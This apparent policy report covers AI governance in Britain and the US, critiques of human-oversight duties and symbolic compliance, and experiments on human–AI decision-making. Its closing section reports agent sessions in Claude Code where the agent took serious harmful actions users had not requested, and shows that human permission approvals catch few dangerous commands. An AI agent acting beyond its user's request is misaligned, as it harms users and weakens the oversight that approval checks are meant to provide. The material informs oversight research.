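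Narayan took a different tone on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The instruction to developers was a request, because no British law imposes that duty. He told Parliament the same day that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He also announced work on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm and how to verify developers' claims independently.

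He also announced that the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. The changes might cover reporting of near misses and the risk of AI systems evading human oversight. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. More detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

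The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill illustrates sector-based legislation and its limits. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister explains that the bill's scope is "tight" because it concentrates on essential services whose failure could threaten lives. The bill could lead a hospital or water company to report an incident involving an AI agent, but it would not help a job applicant whom a retailer's software had wrongly rejected.

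On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to regulate frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also worried that a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American systems. A few days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

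Ministers said in 2024 that they did not yet understand the risks well enough to write good rules, whereas Reynolds is concerned that Britain lacks the bargaining power to impose even good rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants legislation, accepts part of his premise, noting that most leading developers are American or Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. But its chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

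Developers are unlikely to give up British customers lightly, and the EU, though a much larger market, has had binding duties on frontier developers since August 2025. Early access for government scientists is easier to withdraw, because it earns developers no revenue and depends on their goodwill. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep it. Reynolds may therefore be right that a clumsy law would harm the institute, but testing that companies might end because Parliament passed a law is a fragile safeguard.

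In 2024 the government also set several conditions for legislating on highly capable models. These conditions do not bind today's ministers, but they are a fair way to judge whether the argument for waiting still holds.

| Condition set in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are no longer adequate | Probably met: the committee identified ten gaps, and Narayan said that government could not rely solely on companies |
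| Ministers have identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks | Partly met: they have proposed changes on cyber security, but not the committee's wider measures |
| Ministers are not confident that all relevant companies will carry out voluntary measures effectively | Unclear: the institute is testing new models, but its access depends on continued cooperation |
| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks | Largely met for frontier models, since the committee found no adequate power to restrict or halt their deployment |
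| Legislation would significantly reduce risk without unduly harming innovation and competition | Disputed: this is where Reynolds's concern about access belongs |

The last condition is now the main obstacle. It is also the hardest to satisfy in advance, because nobody can be sure how a developer will respond to a law until Parliament passes one or comes close.

None of this is a reason to leave human oversight off a non-binding list. OpenAI or Google would be very unlikely to withdraw a model because British regulators had received a sixth principle. The risk that developers will withhold models also matters much less for duties on deployers, such as banks and employers, because they can't avoid British law by withholding a new model from Britain.

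### The US federal government and the states

In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI and told officials to remove policies that hindered American leadership in AI. The United States has no general federal AI law and, like Britain, relies mainly on existing agencies and laws. But the federal government has also tried to stop states from adding their own rules.

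Congress has been reluctant to support this. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add similar wording to the annual defence bill later that year also failed.

Trump then turned to executive action, ordering the Justice Department on 11 December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to make some broadband funding conditional on states not having them. He also asked for draft legislation to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. In recommendations for Congress published in March 2026, the White House advised against creating a new federal body to make AI rules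 and favoured existing agencies and industry-led standards.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Companies must keep complying with a state law unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

The best argument for overriding state laws is that 50 legislatures could define a high-risk system in 50 different ways. A small company that sells loan-screening software nationwide might need a different assessment, notice and set of records for each state. OpenAI made a version of this argument in March 2025, when it asked the White House to shield developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

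This supports having one set of rules, but not eliminating rules altogether. If Congress overrode state laws and put nothing in their place, companies would have less paperwork and the public would lose some protection. How much would depend on the sector. Federal law would still protect a rejected borrower, because it forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. But sector law has no obvious substitute for SB 53's requirement that frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it.

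The federal government has been less flexible about its own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using systems that fell short.

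The memorandum applies both ideas to uses as different as medical care and decisions on government benefits, and it adjusts its requirements to the risk. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that context makes general requirements on human oversight unworkable. But the memorandum leaves agencies considerable discretion. They decide which of their systems are high-impact, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct important work.

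## The case that these principles reassure without protecting

Some critics fear that duties on human oversight and internal processes will achieve too little while persuading everyone that the risks are under control. These critics generally want stronger regulation, unlike opponents of AI legislation, who mostly fear that the duties will cost too much. Those who want stronger regulation argue that overseers often cannot do what the law expects of them, and that organisations can satisfy regulators with committees and documents that change nothing. A weak safeguard may then be worse than none, because it helps a bad system win approval.

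### Green's argument about human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings, on how people should oversee the algorithms governments use. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the system produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score. His criticism therefore doesn't cover people who set limits beforehand or review the statistics afterwards.

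Green thinks all three kinds of policy fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions rarely apply, because in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision already, and an agency without one can add someone to rubber-stamp the results. Discretion helps only if officials can tell when the system is wrong, and Green cites a large body of research suggesting that they usually can't. Policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement don't define it. They suggest that overseers should understand the system, weigh all the other evidence and be free to disagree, but Green argues that each of these is either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

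His explanation is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. A loan officer at the bank who could reliably identify the bad scores would have little need for the scores.

This argument goes too far when the person knows something the system does not. The loan officer may have read that an applicant's employer closed last week, and she can see that this matters without being better than the model at predicting defaults. But such cases call for an officer who looks for missing facts, which is a narrower job than general quality control.

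### How oversight can make a bad system acceptable

Green's second claim is that human oversight policies give flawed systems legitimacy they have not earned. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed it on condition that judges used their discretion and received a list of the concerns. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

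Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score may not change any sentence, judges have no reason to look at it. If it may change a sentence, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to affect how long somebody spends in prison. The score's quality would matter even if, as a defender of the ruling could argue, it carried some weight without being decisive, because it would still change the outcome of close cases.

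The oversight condition did little harm if Wisconsin's judges would have used COMPAS anyway. The ruling is still decent evidence for Green's argument, because the court relied on judicial discretion in permitting the tool's use.

Oversight also lets an agency describe the same system in two ways. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. Green notes that the service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it only a "second opinion" when critics object.

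He adds that even perfect overseers would not resolve objections to a system's purpose. Opponents of police facial recognition, for example, may dislike it more if it becomes accurate, and good oversight would make it harder for them to argue for a ban. This part of the argument rests on a view about policing, and someone who thinks police should have the technology would see better oversight simply as an improvement.

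### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they wrongly concluded that the reactor had enough water. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the pipe problem that started the accident. Early newspaper reports nevertheless blamed human error.

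In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers watching automated systems rather than flying by hand. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so only the pilots could have failed.

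The same could happen under a human oversight duty. A developer that has supplied a stop button and a warning screen can say that its product met the requirement and that the fault lies with whoever failed to press the button. Korea's requirement to publish overseers' names helps rejected applicants, but it also makes it easier for the public to blame those overseers.

Green describes a case in Detroit in which police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers. The police chief later said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers were the ones disciplined. The detective and his commanding officer were at fault for treating such a match as proof, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use an unreliable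 system in a largely Black city, despite its known weakness on Black faces.

Sometimes the blame falls on the technology instead of the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her few, well-chosen cases show that operators can take an unfair share of the blame, but not how often they do. The cases also suggest a remedy, which is keeping records that show what the operator could see and do at the time.

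### Humanwashing

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) compares loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. The phrase suggests safety without specifying what the person does. In robotics, a control loop carries information to the operator and instructions back to the machine, but in everyday speech, keeping somebody in the loop only means keeping them informed. A retailer could truthfully say that its recruiter is in the loop if she receives a weekly email listing the rejected candidates, even though she has no control over any decision.

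The law can encourage companies to claim human involvement. The EU's data protection rules and Korea's guidelines do so by easing a company's duties when a person takes part. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn by the Commission, would have created a similar incentive.

They recommend asking what effect the person has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. They haven't measured how common humanwashing is, and have so far only proposed surveys and observation of people who do this work. But their question is a good test for a national framework. "A human must be in the loop" fails it, whereas "a named person must be able to reverse a rejection before the vacancy closes" at least gives an inspector something to check.

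### Green's alternative: prove that the oversight works first

Green would keep people involved and proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing before adopting it for important decisions. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and whether tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate, fair and open to inspection.

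| | Algorithm not shown to be trustworthy | Algorithm shown to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needs little discretion | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | The algorithm makes most or all decisions |
| Decision needs a lot of discretion | People decide alone | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how they perform together. Researchers would first watch members of the public use the system in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and try out ways to reduce mistakes. They would then repeat the tests with the judges or social workers who would use the system. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that people could oversee the algorithm and that it improved their decisions. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example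 by checking whether staff overruled the system more often for one racial group than another.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already have to publish a report on the likely effects of a surveillance technology and get the council's approval before they use it. Green suggests that state and federal agencies invite and answer public comments, as US agencies do when they make regulations.

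When Green wrote, none of the policies he studied required testing people and algorithms together before deployment. Germany's draft standard on human oversight comes closer to this, as it includes a heading on testing for automation bias. Green's proposal is harder to apply to private companies, because no elected council could review every employer's hiring software. It also depends on a thorough written justification from an organisation that wants a particular answer, which leads to the second criticism.

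### Symbolic compliance

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied these structures for decades, found that many had little effect on who was hired or promoted, but they became so common that lawyers and judges began to treat them as evidence of compliance. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that the law is supposed to control shape its meaning.

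Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that US judges increasingly deferred to such structures, treating a policy or procedure as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether it worked. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) then studied how this affected case outcomes in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. By the end of the period, about a third of opinions involved deference.

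In one case, a woman who said her supervisor had harassed her had not used the company's complaint procedure. The procedure required her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

In the statistical model, each structure that a judge accepted without scrutiny cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. Each structure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70%, so an unexamined structure helped the employer nearly as much as one found adequate.

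The study cannot prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge may have settled on the result first and mentioned the policy afterwards. But Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern at a stage of litigation where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour, which makes it less likely that judges were deliberately using the policy as an excuse. They also argue that the direction of cause matters little, because employers learn either way that a weak policy will protect them.

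Krawiec makes a related argument about corporate crime and misconduct in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), published soon after the Enron scandal. American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. The outward signs of such a programme are easy to copy, and a court reviewing one after an offence will struggle to tell whether it is real. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy some protection without changing its behaviour. Honest companies waste money too, because they must match the industry's usual structures or risk harsher treatment when something goes wrong.

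Krawiec objected that the law gave so much credit for compliance programmes, which nobody could easily measure. She did not conclude that the programmes are inherently bad, and she thought most managers were probably sincere.

### Does the same thing happen with AI?

AI law has the features that made symbolic compliance possible in employment law. Its duties use vague words such as "appropriate" and "effective", companies are the first to interpret them, and harm is hard to observe from outside. A bank could set up an AI ethics committee with a charter and monthly meetings, never allow it to stop a product, and still pass an inspection that checked only whether the committee existed.

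Research on the industry partly supports this worry. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics staff, concludes that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity, meaning that companies help define what counts as compliance with the rules they are under. It warns against relying on companies' internal efforts without robust regulation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews studies in which practitioners often complain about rules that add work but have little effect. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) explains that if customers can see a vendor's documents but not the harm its product does, the vendor has an economic incentive to invest in the documents alone.

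*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and proposes that more regulation may leave organisations with less control over their AI, because visible governance structures grow faster than the power to intervene. Testing this hypothesis would require evidence from companies before and after a new law takes effect, and the main EU duties on high-risk systems have not yet started.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners sorted legal requirements by impact and effort. They rated human oversight, logging and performance monitoring highly because they thought these helped users or developers. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management low because they thought these mainly served auditors. They took the same duty more seriously when they saw it as a way to understand and improve their own system. This was a single workshop, but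 the result is more hopeful because it suggests that symbolic compliance depends partly on how regulators and managers explain a requirement, not only on whether the company is cynical.

### What critics would require instead, or as well

The critics all want someone outside the organisation to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, but they disagree about who should decide and when.

*Independent checks.* An auditor can test whether a lender's system treats similar applicants alike, rather than confirming that the lender has a fairness policy. For frontier models, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks for mandatory standards not written by developers, testing before release, and independent assurance that developers meet the standards. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has weakened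 or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Because no independent market for such checks exists yet, ARI wants the government to provide them at first. Government-approved private assessors could take over later, but the government would keep the power to act if they failed.

Besides enforcing rules, bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees and can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, would extend this model to AI. The law would forbid a company to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation unless it submitted to supervision. Officials could then monitor how the company used models internally, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke its licence. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for a constant supervisory presence, and stresses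 that without the threat of punishment, supervisors could observe companies but not make them change.

Supervision is harder to satisfy with paperwork, because an official who attends meetings can see whether anyone acts on the risk report. But Wills warns of officials who become too friendly with a richer and better-informed industry, of arbitrary decisions, and of the theft of secrets from the regulator. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation would work. He thinks frontier AI meets this condition, but few people would say the same of an ordinary hiring tool.

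In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) propose a licensing system that would presume a high-risk model unlawful until its developer shows that it is fair, accurate and does not discriminate. They develop the idea in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). The maker of the hiring tool would have to prove this before selling it, instead of leaving a rejected candidate to prove her case afterwards. They accept that this might look unworkable for companies of all sizes, and suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms.

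The United States briefly had something like licensing in June 2026. According to ARI, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for such decisions, so that they don't depend on current politics.

*Liability.* Courts could make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, whatever their internal policies say. ARI argues that complying with a federal AI law should not give a developer immunity or a presumption that it acted properly. This follows from the research on symbolic compliance, since a company gains little from an empty policy that does not protect it in court. But if good processes earned no credit, a company might be less willing to investigate its mistakes, because doing so could create documents that a claimant could use. Liability also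 applies only after the damage is done, and the people harmed must show what caused it.

### The defenders' replies

Supporters of the two principles can accept much of the evidence and still want to keep them, because bad oversight is a reason to write a better duty. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, treats human oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management. It defines effective oversight by whether it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, including harm that the overseers themselves introduce. A duty written this way would require the bank to show that its loan officers improve decisions, which is close to what Green wants.

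Green agrees that design can help, for example by asking people to record their own view before they see the algorithm's. He calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question, but doubts that training or design will remove the problem entirely. He would keep a system out of use until tests support the proposed oversight, while supporters of a general principle would usually let deployment continue as the oversight improves. Green's position is more persuasive for decisions that are serious and hard to reverse, such as prison sentences.

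The defenders' reply on internal processes is stronger. External checks can add to these processes but cannot replace them, because every outside check needs something to inspect. A supervisor cannot review a developer's risk assessment if nobody wrote one. An auditor needs logs to find out whether recruiters ever overruled the hiring tool, and a licensing authority needs test results. Even records from an insincere process can be useful, since they may show that managers knew about a problem and ignored it.

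Edelman's research is not a case against all internal structures either. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that employers held accountable for concrete goals and timetables did promote more women and people from minorities, while diversity training achieved little. They advise regulators who recommend internal structures to use tangible measures of whether those structures work. The bank, for example, might report how many wrongful refusals its officers caught rather than how many officers completed a course.

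The critics' warning about legitimacy applies less to a voluntary principle than to a statute. A company cannot use a voluntary principle as a legal defence, though it can still advertise that it follows one. The danger grows when a government rewards compliance, for example with a lower penalty or an exemption.

Supporters of the two principles, advocates of light regulation and these critics disagree on three factual questions: whether overseers are effective under realistic working conditions, whether internal processes change what organisations do, and whether either principle needs legal force enough to justify the cost.

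## Can people oversee AI systems effectively?

People can oversee some AI systems well, but in many experiments, a person with the final say did worse than the AI would have done alone. How well oversight works depends mostly on whether the person has information the system lacks and on how many decisions they have to check.

### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor the bank's loan-screening system, a loan officer must have the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. Each of these steps can fail separately. The software might never show her that an applicant's income lies outside the range of the model's training data. It might show this in small grey type that she stops noticing after a week. Or she might read the warning and conclude that the applicant is a bad risk, when the warning means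 only that the score is unreliable.

To intervene, an overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical way of doing so. For example, an overseer who can suspend all automated lending is unlikely to do so over one doubtful loan application.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from earlier research: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. An exhausted officer lacks self-control in this sense, and one whose bonus depends on closing files quickly may lack the right intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and that people struggle to stay alert during long periods of passive monitoring. Staff who rely on AI also get less practice, so they may lose the expertise they need to oversee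 it.

Legislators can fairly easily require a stop button and a training course, but it is much harder to require that overseers stay attentive. Adding a second overseer doesn't necessarily solve this problem. One study applied its framework to a hiring system and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave problems to the other.

### How a reviewer can add more errors than she removes

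Suppose the bank's system makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. A loan officer reviews all 10,000. She catches 200 of the 500 errors (40%) but also overrules 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions (3%).

| | System alone | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| System errors that remain | 500 | 300 |
| Correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones | 0 | 285 |
| Total errors | 500 | 585 |

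The reviewer leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone, but her review still increases the number of errors by 17%. Correct decisions outnumber errors by 19 to one, so by wrongly changing 3% of them she adds more errors than she removes, even though she corrects a much larger share of the errors.

She would improve the result if she caught more than 285 errors (57%) without overruling any more correct decisions. She would also improve it if she still caught 200 errors but wrongly overruled fewer than 200 correct decisions, or about 2.1%. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrules, her review reduces errors when:

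*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The same officer would be useful with a less accurate system. If the system made 1,000 errors, she would catch 400 and add 270, reducing the total to 870. If it made only 100 errors, she would catch 40 and add 297, raising the total to 357. At these detection and override rates, she helps only when the system is wrong more than about 7% of the time, so a more accurate system needs a more careful reviewer.

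Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious may not help, because someone who overrules the model more readily will catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions. She needs a better way to tell them apart. For example, the bank could let her overrule a score only when a document contradicts the data the model used. If she then caught 120 errors and introduced 20, the total number of errors would fall to 400.

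This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. A wrongful refusal might cause a family to lose its home, while a wrongful approval might cost the bank a few hundred pounds. In the original example, the review would still be worthwhile if the errors the officer caught were, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as those she introduced.

### Experiments with people and AI together

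*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI systems performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a loan officer might after seeing a score.

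Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

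If the bank's loan officers are going to make the decisions anyway, the first result is encouraging, because AI would probably help them. If the bank would otherwise let the system decide, it needs to know whether adding an officer improves on the system alone. This depended heavily on who was better at the task: the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

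One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Participants could often tell when the AI had misidentified a bird, but they were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for overruling the AI on that task. This supports Green's objection to asking staff to correct a system that an agency bought because it outperforms them.

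These experiments used older AI systems, and the losses varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis, in *AutoAnalysis*, of 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone.

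AI agents did nearly all the work of the new analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. But the overall pattern matches that of the earlier analysis, even though the two share almost no studies.

Results varied widely between experiments, and average scores are a poor guide to rare disasters. A bank could reasonably accept slightly less accurate lending decisions if its officers prevented one catastrophic failure. Still, the evidence contradicts the common assumption that a final human check improves any system.

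### Professionals with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. The researchers then trained AI tools to predict who would do well. The "generic" tools used details such as age and education, along with gender and nationality, which the "fair" tools left out.

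1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 had no AI help, 474 had a fair AI tool and 477 had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and generic tools, even though the researchers had warned users of the generic tools that relying on them could lead to discrimination. Their screens also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, with a double plus beside "Male" and a double minus beside "Female". Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men. The fair tools removed this difference, but the professionals discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic tools.

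The professionals often overruled the tools. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They overruled the tools partly because of their own preferences. Germans, for example, tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Since the generic tools strongly favoured men, professionals who often ignored them probably discriminated less than the tools would have alone. But their oversight did not cancel out the tools' bias, and it added some of their own.

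The experiment may underestimate what a good loan officer could do. By design, the professionals saw the same facts about applicants as the AI, so they couldn't use knowledge that the tool lacked. The payments were also small and rewarded choosing a high performer rather than treating applicants fairly.

The researchers later interviewed 13 participants, who generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A longer report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, letting them justify overrides, and monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions. For the bank, monitoring would mean comparing outcomes for men and women after its officers had reviewed the scores, because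 testing the software alone would miss any bias the officers added.

### When the advice is wrong

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, describes several experiments on automation bias. In a 2023 study, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but still made many more mistakes than usual.

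People overseeing an AI system can accept its mistakes or discount its good advice. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters using a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than those using a deliberately imperfect one. In a 2023 study, people gave too little weight to correct AI advice.

The experiment with recruiters poses a problem for legislators who require both accurate systems and effective human oversight, because improving the system can make the oversight worse. A recruiter who rarely sees a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one. Including a few CVs with deliberately wrong scores would test recruiters and give them practice at spotting errors.

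The evidence is mixed on whether explaining each recommendation helps overseers. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed the results. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, so it cannot show that the explanations caused the gain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites a 2024 experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the damage from incorrect advice. A plausible explanation can presumably also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

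### Where people helped

People improved results most when they were better at the task than the AI, as with the bird photographs. Dividing the work also looks promising. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Their earlier analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

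HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of bank lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. At the bank, the model could estimate the risk of default while a loan officer verified documents and asked applicants about missed payments.

Faas and colleagues asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases. The researchers recorded what participants thought of these methods but did not measure how many errors each method caught.

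There is still good mathematical reason to expect selective review to work better. Suppose that 2,000 of the bank's 10,000 files are borderline and contain 300 of the 500 errors. If the officer reviews only those files, with the same detection and false override rates as before, she catches 120 errors and adds 51. Total errors fall from 500 to 431, whereas reviewing every file raised them to 585. She would also have five times as long for each file, which should make her more accurate.

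This works only if the bank can tell which files are likely to contain errors. A system that is confidently wrong about an unusual group of applicants would not mark their files as borderline, so the officer should also check a random sample of the rest.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a long series of commands, and users probably see far fewer plans than commands. Many of the rejections may have had nothing to do with safety, since a user can prefer another way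 of writing the program.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers stopped only six of the commands that the automated check allowed. Using both would have caught 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

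Anthropic published these results when it was replacing individual approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Because every substituted command was dangerous, the experiment did not test how often the automated check blocks harmless ones. This omission matters less here than in lending, because a wrongly blocked command usually causes only a delay, whereas deleting a database can do permanent damage.

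Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment's results because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may have used the two modes for different work. An AI model also graded the harm.

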